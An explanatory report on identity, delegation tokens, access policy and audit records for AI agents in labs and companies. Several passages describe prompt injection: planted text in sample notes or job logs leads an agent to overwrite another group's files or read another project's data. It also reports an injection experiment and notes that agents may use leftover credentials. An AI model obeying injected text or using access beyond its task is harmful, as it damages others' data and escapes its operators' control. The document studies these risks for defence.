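# Governing AI agents in scientific and enterprise infrastructure: identity, access, audit records and oversight

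## What do AI agents do inside laboratories and companies, and why is it hard to hold them to account?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it plan steps and act through tools, with limited human direction. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to act on, an agent can change a company's code, move a sample under an X-ray beam or start a job on a supercomputer, then look at the result and choose its next step. By the end of 2026, agents were doing such work in research laboratories and large companies, often under the account of the person who had started them. To govern them, an organisation has to know which agent acted, for whom and with what authority, limit what each agent can reach, keep records that outsiders can trust, and be able to stop an agent that goes wrong. Computer security has long-established ways of doing this for employees and ordinary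 programs, but agents behave differently from both.

### How an agent acts

Definitions of an agent depend on who chooses the next step, though their wording differs. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes systems that can decide and act with limited human supervision to pursue complex goals. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as a research agent only if the system, not a human, chooses the next action within at least one stage of research. A scientist who types a question, reads the answer and types another is therefore not running an agent.

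A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. The harness sends the model the task, along with the name, purpose and required inputs of each available tool. The model replies with either text for the user or a structured request to use a tool, for example to acquire an image at a given position. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer or somebody interrupts it. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses, and several laboratories have written their own.

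Because requests pass through the harness, it is the natural place to log them, hold them for approval or block them. But it cannot catch everything. One tool on an X-ray microscope at Argonne National Laboratory runs any Python code the agent supplies, so a single call can do many things. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, warn in particular against scripts that bypass the checks by opening their own connection to the instrument.

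Tools usually run outside the harness, in separate programs called tool servers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common interface that lets a server publish a list of its tools, which any harness that follows the protocol can find and call. This saves a lot of labour at Argonne's Advanced Photon Source, which feeds X-rays to many experimental stations known as beamlines. Dozens of beamlines there describe their instruments in the same format, so one MCP server can serve all of them. Two of that server's tools act on the hardware as soon as an agent calls them, and the server has no step at which a person approves the action. This is deliberate. Du and colleagues argue that approval belongs in the harness, where the operator sits, but they add that a harness without an approval step will move the hardware unreviewed. Whether anyone approved a given movement therefore depends on which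 harness was connected.

### Agents at work in 2026

Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, let a team of agents run a beamline at Brookhaven National Laboratory under one scientist's direction. A lead agent turned the scientist's instructions into tasks for the others. Separate agents controlled the instrument, analysed the X-ray patterns, ran the statistical software that proposes where to measure next, and produced live plots. All were built on Claude Code. Over three sessions and more than 50 hours, the team mapped films of self-assembled nanoparticles. Such an experiment conventionally needs three experts. Setting up a basic one at this beamline used to take about six hours, and the researchers estimate that it would take one hour now that the connections exist.

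According to a later review of the complete message record, the scientist wrote less than 1% of the text. The lead agent made 53–58% of the decisions and the scientist made 31–38%, but when one participant proposed an idea and another decided on it, the scientist made the decision slightly more than half the time. Language models did most of the counting. The study covers only one scientist at one beamline, so the percentages may not apply to other teams. Still, they give an idea of how much agents can do between instructions from the person responsible for the experiment.

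The Molecular Foundry (2026), a nanoscience facility at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, describes a more restricted agent for an electron microscope. Claude Sonnet 4.5 works through four MCP servers, one for the microscope, one for the detectors and two for databases, and annotates and uploads the dataset it collects. It can call only tools that the developers defined beforehand. The Brookhaven agents, by contrast, wrote and edited code while the experiment ran, typically making the first edit three to four minutes after the scientist's decision. This made them more adaptable, but it also makes their possible actions much harder to list in advance.

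Most published figures on companies' use of agents concern software. According to The Decoder's *Salesforce claims AI agents cut a 231-day migration to 13 days*, the software firm Salesforce moved its whole development organisation to agents and counted 79% more merged code changes per developer in April 2026 than a year earlier. Salesforce also says it took 13 days to finish a job it had estimated at 231 person-days. These are the company's own figures, and the second appears to compare days of labour with calendar days.

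The volume of code changes made with AI agents puts pressure on oversight. *Shipping 100+ PRs to production in a week* (2026) reports that one person at the company Imprint merged 170 changes in seven days. The company's internal cloud harness produced 153 of them, and about 150 of the 170 went into production automatically. Reading those 150, about 21 a day, would take seven hours every day at twenty minutes each. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify, where the monthly count of merged changes more than doubled, re-examined its testing, monitoring and ability to reverse bad changes.

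### A scientist, an agent and a weekend of beam time

A materials scientist with a weekend at a beamline might want to find where the crystal structure of a thin film changes. On Friday evening the scientist logs in, describes the goal to an agent and goes home. The agent chooses positions on the film, has the beamline measure them, and submits analysis jobs to a supercomputer. It uses the results to pick new positions, and writes the processed data to a dataset that several research groups share.

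The scientist is invented, but each part of the example has a working counterpart. Agents chose measurements at Brookhaven, and the Berkeley microscope agent uploads its own data. One Argonne beamline already sends images to a computing centre for analysis and collects the results through shared file storage. ALCF's *Data analysis at the speed of light source experiments* describes a wider effort to link the laboratory's beamlines to its supercomputers so that researchers can analyse data while an experiment is running.

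Security engineers would begin by listing the principals, which are all the people, programs and agents that a computer system can identify and give rights to. Here they include the scientist, the agent, any further agents it starts, and the program that controls the beamline. Authentication establishes which principal is making a request, for instance by checking a password or a cryptographic key. Authorization determines whether that principal may do what it asks. The supercomputer may authenticate the agent and still reject its job because the project has used up its computing hours.

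The agent has no beam time of its own, so it works on authority that the scientist passes to it, which is called delegation. The proof of that authority is often a token, a short piece of data, usually signed, that the agent presents to show what it may do. Under the principle of least privilege, a principal gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. For this agent, that might mean permission to add files to one folder until Monday morning, even though the scientist can delete the whole dataset.

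These checks establish who is making a request, but they do much less about prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads redirects it away from its assigned task. A model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, so it can treat a sentence in another group's sample notes as an instruction. The request that follows comes from the right agent with a valid token, and every system it reaches may correctly accept it. Booth and colleagues ask for ways to prevent injection and, separately, for ways to limit the damage once it has happened, which suggests they don't expect prevention to work every time.

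An organisation keeps an audit trail of who did what, when and with what authority, so that others can check it later. Provenance is another kind of record, which shows how a result came about: its data, software, settings, decisions and responsible parties. An audit trail could show that an agent wrote a certain file at 3:12 on Sunday morning on a scientist's behalf, without showing why the agent measured the left half of a film closely and skipped the right.

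A case from Brookhaven shows that the setting an agent confirms can differ from what the instrument does. The agents had set the smallest distance between measurements to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed the setting, but the instrument kept measuring on a 0.05 mm grid. The scientist noticed the error on a plot, and one of the other agents then corrected the code. A log of the setting would have been accurate, but anyone who relied on it would have misdescribed the experiment.

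### Why older arrangements fit badly

Organisations control access to their systems in two main ways. They give employees accounts with fairly broad rights, which is tolerable because a person works slowly, uses little of that access, and has to explain any misuse to an employer. A program gets its own account with narrow rights. This is practical because the program does the same thing each time, so an administrator can work out what access it needs.

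An agent chooses its own steps, which undermines the second method. Booth and colleagues describe how to establish least privilege for an agent as an open question, because the actions it will need to take are not fully predictable at deployment. If the administrator grants too little access, the agent may stall overnight while the beam is running. If the administrator grants enough for every eventuality, the agent may misuse the excess access by mistake or because of an injected instruction. Booth and colleagues also warn that an agent may combine sources that a user is allowed to see separately into an answer that the user should not have.

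The speed of agents undermines the first method. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research staff used the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human researcher's workday, and that a growing share of researchers ran four or more agents at once, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. Hours of agent work are an imperfect measure of activity, but an approval process designed around a person's pace still has to handle the extra work.

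If an agent runs inside a scientist's own login session, it can reach everything the scientist can, and the beamline, the supercomputer and the dataset may all record the scientist as the author of every action. Du and colleagues point out that add-ons for one open-source harness run with the user's full system permissions, and they recommend a separate account with few rights for code that agents write. They treat the agent as a "fallible operator" because the model may misread or misapply a limit described in a prompt, so important limits have to be built into the control software or the hardware.

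One could overstate how new the problem is. Most of what Du and colleagues propose is ordinary engineering, such as separate accounts, locks that stop two users from controlling one instrument at the same time, and hard limits on how far a motor can travel. Booth and colleagues ask how AI agents differ from other software agents and leave the question open. Familiar engineering measures can contain much of the damage, but they are less help in deciding who is answerable for a step that no person chose.

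Suppose that on Monday the scientist finds two hundred of another group's files overwritten. Someone has to find out whether the change came from the scientist's account, the agent, or a second agent that the first one had started. They also need to know whether permission to use the beamline included permission to alter shared data, who decided that, and whether something the agent had read led it to overwrite the files. Another question is whether the other group can check the new results without relying on the agent's own summary. If somebody tried to stop the agent on Saturday night, it matters whether the jobs already waiting at the supercomputer stopped as well. The facility, the scientist's employer and the funder may each have rules about all this, some much more binding than others.

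### Guidelines, standards, contracts and laws

That last point causes much confusion because the same demand can appear in documents with very different legal weight. Du and colleagues recommend that logs identify the authenticated caller, the tool, the values supplied and the result. The table shows how a demand like this appears in six kinds of rule.

| Kind of rule | What it would look like for logging | Whom it binds |
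|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guideline | Advice to log every tool call with the caller's identity | Nobody |
| Technical standard | A fixed format for log entries, so that one maker's software can read another's | In practice, makers who want their products to work together |
| Control catalogue | An entry in a list of safeguards, worded so that an auditor can test it | Organisations that adopt the catalogue, by choice or because another rule requires it |
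| Certification | An assessor's finding that a company's logging meets a named set of requirements | Companies that seek it, often because customers expect it |
| Contract clause | A promise to a customer to keep such logs for a set period | The parties to the contract |
| Law | A duty to keep logs, which a regulator or court can enforce | Everyone within the law's scope |

The catalogue of controls that comes up most often in US government work is NIST's Special Publication 800-53. A control is a specific safeguard that an organisation can put in place and an auditor can test. A control overlay selects and adapts controls for one kind of system, and NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to write overlays for several kinds, including agents. Its title follows the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order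 of 29 September that directs US agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" (AI) in non-statutory documents. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reports that both terms refer to the same technologies.

A demand can also move from one row of the table to another. If a government contract requires a supplier to follow a guideline, the guideline binds that supplier once the contract takes effect. A NIST document that is voluntary for private companies can therefore become a condition of selling to the government.

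## How can a system tell which agent is acting, and for whom?

An agent needs a credential to access a system, and the quickest option is to give it one that a person already has. In August 2026 NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by the identity specialists Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, criticised this and several other shortcuts that organisations take when they deploy agents. Each shortcut makes it harder to establish afterwards who did what, and security engineers have warned against most of them for decades.

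### Shared passwords, permanent keys and local accounts

If the scientist from the weekend experiment shares a password with the agent, the logs will record the agent's work as the scientist's. *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), written in March by a group within the OpenID Foundation, a login-standards body, mentions insurers whose AI agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. If a decision is disputed, nobody can tell from the log whether the adjuster or the agent made it. Adjusters therefore cannot prove that they did nothing wrong, and can blame the agent for decisions they made themselves. The response gives no names or counts, so its examples show that the practice occurs in serious settings but not how often.

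An API key, a fixed string that a program sends with each request, proves only that the sender has the key. If five agents share one, nobody can tell from the log which of them sent a request, or whether it came from an outsider who had copied the key. NIST notes that keys often lie unprotected in configuration files and logs. Long-lived tokens are little better, and the OpenID Foundation group found a production system whose tokens lasted four months. Even so, in March 2026 most language-model services, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, still required API keys for direct access.

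An agent that runs in the scientist's own account on a laptop leaves the same misleading log. It doesn't need a password because the scientist has already logged in. The laboratory may also not know that the agent exists, which makes it hard to keep a central list of agents. Even so, NIST expects local agents to remain in use because people find them convenient.

These habits appear to be widespread. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 standards, papers and industry reports, cites a finding that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as principals in their own right and 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

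### Giving the agent an identity of its own

NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. Engineers can start from workload identity, which they already use for ordinary programs, when an agent runs on a company's or laboratory's servers. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) defines a name for each workload, meaning one running instance of a piece of software, and a signed document that proves the name belongs to that workload.

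The laboratory's administrators might register the name *spiffe://lab.example/agents/film-mapper* and list the properties a program must have to receive it, such as the software image it started from and the system account it runs under. When the agent starts, it requests its identity from a helper program on the same machine, which is part of SPIRE, the main implementation of SPIFFE. The helper inspects the agent's properties itself and, if they match the list, supplies a short-lived signed document. A rogue program on the same machine cannot obtain the document just by requesting it, and nobody has to store a password in a file. Two programs that hold such documents can authenticate each other and encrypt their connection.

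That check covers only one connection. If the agent's request passes through a gateway on its way to the dataset, the dataset's server has authenticated the gateway but has no proof of where the request began. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on this problem called Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE). With a WIMSE proof token, the agent uses a private key to sign details of each request, including its destination and time. The signature travels with the request, so services further along can check it. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the payments company Block already runs SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together in production.

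These documents and signatures identify a running program, and they stay valid even if a prompt injection redirects the program. The OpenID Foundation group distinguishes five identities that people tend to confuse: the code, the running instance, the context that shapes its behaviour, the holder of the credential, and the subject on whose behalf it acts. SPIFFE mainly identifies the running instance, so the system needs another way to identify the subject, in this case the scientist.

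### Adding the person the agent acts for

OAuth 2.0, the standard behind many "connect this app to your account" buttons, lets a person give a program limited access without sharing a password. The person approves the request, an authorization server issues an access token, and the program presents the token to the service that holds the data. The token carries one or more scopes, which are labels for what its holder may do.

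Most such tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) ties the token to a private key that stays with the agent, so a thief who copies the token from a log cannot use it. The agent uses this key to sign the method, address and time of each request, and the service checks the signature against the public key named in the token.

An access token can name the scientist and leave out the agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the IETF standard RFC 8693, defines a way to swap one token for another that can name both. The requesting program sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents the scientist, and may add an actor token, which represents the agent. If it sends only the subject token, the new token names only the scientist, and services that receive it cannot tell the agent from the scientist.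 The standard calls this impersonation. If it sends both, the server can issue a delegation token, which names the scientist as the subject and the agent in a separate "act" field.

However, Jones and colleagues let the server's configuration and policy determine whether a token identifies the agent, so a laboratory can adopt the standard in full and still issue tokens that omit its agents. They also define an optional field, "may_act", that names who may act for the scientist. The authorization server can use it to refuse a program that has obtained the scientist's token but is not authorized to act for the scientist.

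### A token for the weekend experiment

Here is a simplified token that the scientist's agent might use on Sunday morning to add a file to the shared dataset. Real tokens give times as a count of seconds and carry a signature that lets the dataset's server detect any alteration.

```
{
  "iss":   "https://login.lab.example",
  "sub":   "scientist@lab.example",
  "act":   { "sub": "spiffe://lab.example/agents/film-mapper" },
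  "aud":   "https://data.lab.example",
  "scope": "film-study:add-files",
  "exp":   "Sunday 03:20",
  "cnf":   { "jkt": "fingerprint of the film-mapper's key" }
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | The authorization server that created the token |
| sub (subject) | The person whose authority the agent is using |
| act (actor) | The agent making the request |
| aud (audience) | The only service that should accept the token |
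| scope | What the agent may do there, in this case add files but not change or delete them |
| exp (expiry) | When the token stops working |
| cnf (confirmation) | The key that must sign each request, as DPoP requires |

With this token, the dataset's log can record that the film-mapper added a file for the scientist. Deciding how narrow the scope should be is a separate problem.

An access token that lasts ten minutes will expire many times during a weekend-long experiment, so the agent has to keep getting new ones, even while the scientist is asleep. Jones and colleagues allow for this with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a program uses to obtain new access tokens when the user is absent. This keeps each access token short-lived, but the laboratory must also protect the refresh token and cancel it when the experiment ends.

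Suppose the film-mapper starts a second agent to analyse the images. The easy way is to copy its token and private key to the new agent, in which case the log will attribute the analysis agent's actions to the film-mapper. If the analysis agent has its own workload identity, it can instead present a token received from the film-mapper, prove who it is, and exchange that token for this one:

```
{
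  "iss":   "https://login.lab.example",
  "sub":   "scientist@lab.example",
  "act":   {
    "sub": "spiffe://lab.example/agents/analysis",
    "act": { "sub": "spiffe://lab.example/agents/film-mapper" }
  },
  "aud":   "https://data.lab.example",
  "scope": "film-study:read-files",
  "exp":   "Sunday 03:16",
  "cnf":   { "jkt": "fingerprint of the analysis agent's key" }
}
```

The subject is still the scientist. The outer "act" field now names the analysis agent, which is making the request, and the film-mapper has moved one level inward. A third agent would move both further in. The scope has changed from adding files to reading them, and the key now belongs to the analysis agent.

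### Why chains of delegation are hard

The standard by Jones and colleagues requires a service to base its access decision only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors, which are listed in the nested fields, are "informational only". Suppose the dataset's owners would accept the analysis agent when the scientist's own film-mapper started it, but not when an outside company's agent did. The two tokens might differ only in the inner "act" field, which the dataset's server must ignore when it decides. The authorization server would have to apply the owners' rule before issuing the token, and the owners would have to rely on it to do so.

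The standard also does not specify how to preserve the chain of agents. If one token exchange drops an earlier agent, the resulting token can still be valid. The OpenID Foundation group describes how, when a person's request passes through several agents, the final service may receive only the last agent's name.

Security engineers broadly agree that authority should shrink at every hand-over, so that no agent can pass on more than it received. Otsuka and colleagues argue that this is difficult to enforce because no widely deployed token format carries a delegation chain that every service can verify, and because services have no common vocabulary for comparing scopes. A beamline might have a scope called "measure" and a supercomputer one called "submit", and no program can tell from those names which is narrower.

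The chain may also start with several people. OAuth assumes that one owner grants access to one program. The OpenID Foundation group asks whose permissions should apply when an agent serves a chat channel of twelve people with different levels of access. The same difficulty would arise if several research groups jointly ran an agent on their shared dataset. Giving the agent only the rights that all the groups have in common is safe but may leave it unable to do the work.

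### What the newer drafts add

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) addresses part of the problem within one trust domain (a set of systems under common security rules). When a request arrives from outside, the entry point exchanges its access token for a transaction token. This contains a unique transaction number, the subject, the program that requested the token, the purpose, and details that must not change. Each internal service checks the token and passes it on unaltered. If the services log the transaction number, an investigator can collect the log entries that followed from one request by the scientist's agent.

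A transaction token should last minutes at most, and the sample in the draft lasts six minutes. A job that waits overnight in a supercomputer's queue would therefore need a new token when it starts. The token has no built-in protection against copying, which is one reason for its short life, and it is valid only within its trust domain. By August 2026 the draft had the working group's consensus and was waiting for the write-up that precedes formal review. The group was scheduled to submit the draft in December.

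*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) argues that transaction tokens, which were designed for chains of ordinary services, carry too little information about chains of agents. The draft adds a field that names the originating agent and the current one and counts the hand-overs. The token service replaces the token whenever one agent hands work to another. In the draft, the "act" field always names the agent that obtained the original access token, but under RFC 8693 the outer "act" field names the agent that is acting now. A service that applied the wrong convention would attribute the analysis agent's actions to the film-mapper.

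Several other drafts try to close such gaps. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes one consistent way to represent actors in different kinds of token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six profiles for preserving and validating a chain of actors. They range from chains that the parties declare to chains that others can verify. Some disclose only part of the chain, which could matter to a company that doesn't want to reveal its internal agents. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and drafts lapse after six months unless somebody renews them. Most of these are therefore still proposals, and buyers can't yet insist on them.

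### Tool servers and other companies

Many of an agent's requests reach tool servers through MCP, which has its own authorization rules. For connections over HTTP, the protocol used on the web, MCP adopts OAuth 2.1, a stricter version of OAuth 2.0. OAuth 2.1 prevents one form of credential sharing by forbidding programs from collecting a user's password and trading it for a token. It also requires a program collecting a token to prove that it started the login. These rules don't cover a tool server that runs as a local process on the scientist's laptop, where agents can most easily use a person's account.

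Otsuka and colleagues object that MCP checks an agent's identity when it connects but not again for each tool. At a beamline, an agent that connected to read the list of motors might also be able to move them, unless the server's developers added their own check. They also point out that a tool call carries no verifiable link to the consent or policy that justified it. The server can therefore log which agent moved a motor but cannot show who authorised the movement.

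Another problem is that an employer may not know about connections that cross company boundaries. *ID JWT Authz Grant* (Parecki, 2026) explains that when a user links one application to another through ordinary OAuth, the identity provider (the service that handles the employer's logins) cannot see the link. The IETF's *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (2026) brings the identity provider into the exchange. The agent's application sends the provider proof that the user has logged in and requests access to, for example, a customer database at another company. If the employer's policy allows it, the provider issues a signed grant. The database company's authorization server accepts the grant because the company already relies on that provider for logins, and then issues an access token.

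The employer can then decide centrally which agents may reach which outside services. The integration company Nango reports that a feature based on the grant shipped in MCP on 18 June 2026 and runs in Claude and the code editor VS Code. It depends on an existing login relationship, so it is little help to a university and a supplier that have none.

For organisations in that position, the OpenID Foundation group recommends a shared system of trusted authorities that sign statements about who may issue credentials and which keys are genuine, and offers its own standard, OpenID Federation, as one way to build it. Google's Agent2Agent protocol is lighter. An agent publishes a card describing its skills and operator, and the operator can sign the card, but Otsuka and colleagues note that no third party checks that the description is true. *Transaction Token Authorization Grant Profile for OAuth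 Identity and Authorization Chaining* (O'Dell, 2026) describes how partners that both use transaction tokens can exchange one for a grant that the other side can accept.

### From registration to revocation

A name in a log is useful only if somebody can look it up. The OpenID Foundation group recommends that organisations register their agents, because an organisation cannot apply policy to software it does not know about. Otsuka and colleagues report a similar recommendation from an industry group, which also wants every identity to have an owner of record. The owner need not be the person named in the token. The scientist delegates the weekend's work, but the beamline's software team may own the film-mapper and be responsible for its faults. Keeping such a register accurate will take effort, because companies can have many identities to track. One analysis that Otsuka and colleagues cite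 found 144 non-human identities for every human one in company systems.

The OpenID Foundation group considers it unresolved whether an updated agent keeps its identity. If the software team gives the film-mapper a new model or new instructions, the agent may behave quite differently under the same name. Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal to include a fingerprint of the model in the identity, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. The name would then be more informative, but every model update would require a new identity, and a change to the instructions alone could still go unnoticed.

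Credentials that expire limit the damage when people forget to revoke them. The OpenID Foundation group wants most agents' tokens to expire within minutes, and warns that an agent may still hold refresh tokens after its task is complete. NIST points out that an agent trying to finish its task may find and use leftover credentials, which makes them riskier than they used to be.

Revocation means cancelling a credential before it expires. An administrator should be able to cancel the agent's identity without locking out the scientist, which is another reason not to let them share one. Chains complicate revocation because, under RFC 8693, exchanging one token for another creates no lasting link between them. If an administrator revokes the film-mapper's token at 3:11, the analysis agent's token works until 3:16 unless the laboratory has built a way to pass the cancellation on. Five minutes may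 be tolerable, but the same omission would be serious with a four-month token. A service can also close the gap by checking with the authorization server at every request that the token is still valid, but this adds a step each time.

### Extend the old standards or start again?

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) treats agents as workloads and builds their identities from existing components. The July text, the IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), sets out to apply or extend existing standards "rather than defining new protocols". The WIMSE group had adopted the draft by September. NIST also favours this approach, arguing that the failures it sees are old ones and that organisations can already issue short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens. An organisation waiting for a new design would presumably keep using shared keys.

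Otsuka and colleagues want agent identity designed from first principles. They argue that identity systems for people assume one lasting body, stable traits and legal standing, while an agent can be copied, may keep no memory between sessions, can act differently on the same input, and has no legal standing of its own. A reader from the security company Hushmesh, commenting on NIST's post, argues that anyone who accepts an agent's credentials also depends on the operator's administrators, key storage and infrastructure, and that these dependencies accumulate when agents from several organisations work together. The commenter wants a new architecture that would make these dependencies verifiable, and Hushmesh has been developing this kind of product.

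Agents' unpredictability seems the weakest argument for replacing identity standards. A valid staff badge doesn't show what its holder will do next either, so organisations limit and supervise what staff do. Copying is also less of an obstacle than it sounds. Otsuka and colleagues themselves explain that workload identity can already distinguish thousands of running copies of one agent. The Hushmesh argument is harder to answer. Existing standards can name the agent and the scientist separately inside one laboratory, but the proposals for verifying a whole chain of delegation across several organisations are still drafts, and some define the same field differently.

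Most respondents to NIST's concept paper would rather extend what exists. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports that NIST received around 650 responses, and that Galluzzo described a divided community in which the "evolutionary" camp was larger than the "revolutionary" one. NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has since published a summary of the comments, but its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project's status as soliciting comments.

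## How can an agent's access be limited to its task?

Once a token names both the film-mapper and the scientist, the dataset's server can establish who is making a request. Identity alone does not settle whether the agent may take a particular action for that person and task, as Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*.

### Valid credentials, wrong task

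The confused deputy is a long-known security failure in which a program uses its own authority to do something that the party directing it has no right to do. For instance, a printing service that can write to any file might overwrite one that the user requesting the printout is not allowed to change. This requires no break-in, because the service already has permission to write to the file. Prompt injection can cause the same failure in an agent. If the film-mapper obeys an instruction in another group's sample notes, whoever wrote the notes has in effect used the scientist's access.

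*Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) describes how an agent on a supercomputer could misuse its user's legitimate access. In its example, a researcher asks an agent to find out why a job in project A failed. The researcher also belongs to project B and can submit jobs to several parts of the machine. Misleading text in a log causes the agent to read project B's files or start an unrelated job. The account has permission for each action, although together the actions no longer serve the task. The operating system and the scheduler (the program that assigns computing time) may therefore record only permitted activity by a legitimate user. Li calls this a "hijacked authorized agent".

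The agent cannot ignore the log, because it needs the evidence there to repair the job. The usual safeguards don't help much. A login check verifies the user, file permissions determine what the account may open, and the scheduler records how much computing time the account used. Even a complete record of the agent's actions doesn't show whether a given action came from the researcher's request or from the planted text. The agent overstepped the debugging task, and most supercomputing centres have no record of a task's limits that their systems could enforce.

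Li's paper defines the problem but does not measure how often it occurs. A planned benchmark, TaskBound, would give agents supercomputing tasks with explicit limits, then test whether they finish the work, whether hostile text redirects them, and whether a defence makes the system too awkward to use. No results seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

### Writing the task into the rules

Many organisations use role-based access control, in which a laboratory, for example, attaches permissions to a role such as "beamline user" and gives that role to people. An agent that inherits all of its user's roles can reach both projects. Under attribute-based access control, access depends on properties of the requester, the resource, the action and the circumstances, so a rule could require a file's project to match the project of the agent's current task. This rule would have stopped the agent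 in Li's example, provided somebody had recorded the task's project.

A policy for the weekend experiment might be this short:

```
Agent film-mapper, acting for scientist@lab.example, until Monday 08:00

1. May read any file in /shared
2. May add files to /shared/film-study/weekend
3. May submit jobs charged to film-study,
   up to 2 node-hours each and 40 in total
4. May do nothing else
```

A node-hour is one hour on one of the supercomputer's many machines. Ordinary OAuth scopes are a clumsy way to express rules like these. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, an IETF standard, define a structured alternative that can ask for read access to one directory and write access to one file. The first two lines of the policy would look like this:

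```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "https://lab.example/files",
  "locations": ["https://data.lab.example"],
  "permissions": [
    { "path": "/shared", "access": ["read"] },
    { "path": "/shared/film-study/weekend", "access": ["read", "add"] }
  ]
}]
```

A component outside the model should then check each request against the policy. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, argue that if access checks are left to the model, a hijacked model will approve its own requests. They examined three widely used frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and found that none confines an agent by default, so developers have to add the checks themselves.

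Access control usually has two components. A policy enforcement point receives each request and either carries it out or blocks it. A policy decision point stores the rules and determines whether they allow the request. This separation lets the dataset's server and the supercomputer's job gateway enforce the same rules, and lets an administrator change them without rewriting either system.

Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, standardise the messages between the two components. Their specification comes from AuthZEN, the OpenID Foundation's working group on authorization. The OpenID Foundation's *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026) records a vote of 81 to 1 in its favour, with 25 abstentions. Each question has a subject, an action, a resource and, if needed, a context. The format leaves the choice of policy language to the decision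 point. When the film-mapper tries to save a file on Sunday morning, the dataset's server might send this question, with the time simplified:

```
{
  "subject":  { "type": "agent",
                "id": "spiffe://lab.example/agents/film-mapper",
                "properties": { "acting_for": "scientist@lab.example" } },
  "action":   { "name": "add" },
  "resource": { "type": "file",
                "id": "/shared/film-study/weekend/scan-0412.h5" },
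  "context":  { "time": "Sunday 03:12" }
}
```

The server checks the agent's token before sending the request to the decision point. The decision point confirms that the agent, the scientist and the time match the policy, and that line 2 covers the folder and the action. It replies with `"decision": true`, and the server saves the file.

Two minutes later, the agent reads another group's notes, and a sentence in them prompts it to try to replace that group's results. The token is still valid. The server sends the decision point a similar request, with the action "replace" and a file in the other group's folder. Line 1 allows only reading there and line 2 covers a different folder, so line 4 applies. The decision point returns `"decision": false`, possibly with a reason, and the server must refuse the replacement. It would have succeeded under the scientist's own account, as it did for the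 two hundred overwritten files.

If the planted sentence had led the agent to save a false measurement in its own folder, line 2 of the policy would have allowed it, and no rewording of the policy would prevent this.

*AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026), still a draft, proposes a standard way to turn an agent's MCP tool call and its parameters into an AuthZEN authorization request before the tool runs. This would address the complaint that MCP checks an agent's identity when it connects but not again for each tool.

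Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, tested how well narrow authorization limits the harm an agent's requests can do. Five small language models worked through 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments, in which the material they read contained a hostile instruction. Hagverdiyev recorded each model's next request and sent it unchanged to the same service under a broad token and under three kinds of narrow authorization. Between 8.9% and 37.8% of the requests did harm with the broad token, depending on the model, while none did with narrow authorization.

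The zero follows largely from the study's design. Hagverdiyev wrote the permitted actions for each task by hand and counted a request as harmful only if it fell outside them, so a working check would block every one. The broad-token figures are more informative, although they come from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than those most organisations would use as agents. With narrow tokens, the models were still fooled into the same bad choices, but the service blocked the resulting requests.

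### Limiting what an agent holds and where it runs

With just-in-time credentials, a system issues a credential when a step needs it and lets it expire soon afterwards. The film-mapper would then be unable to submit jobs while it was only reading notes. In an individual draft, *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0*, McGuinness (2026) proposes tying such credentials to an approved task, called a mission. The scientist approves the mission once, and the authorization server issues tokens only for access within the mission and only while it is active. Any wider access needs a new approval. Cancelling the mission stops the server from issuing new tokens, though existing ones may work until they expire. The draft leaves a separate layer to evaluate each action as it happens.

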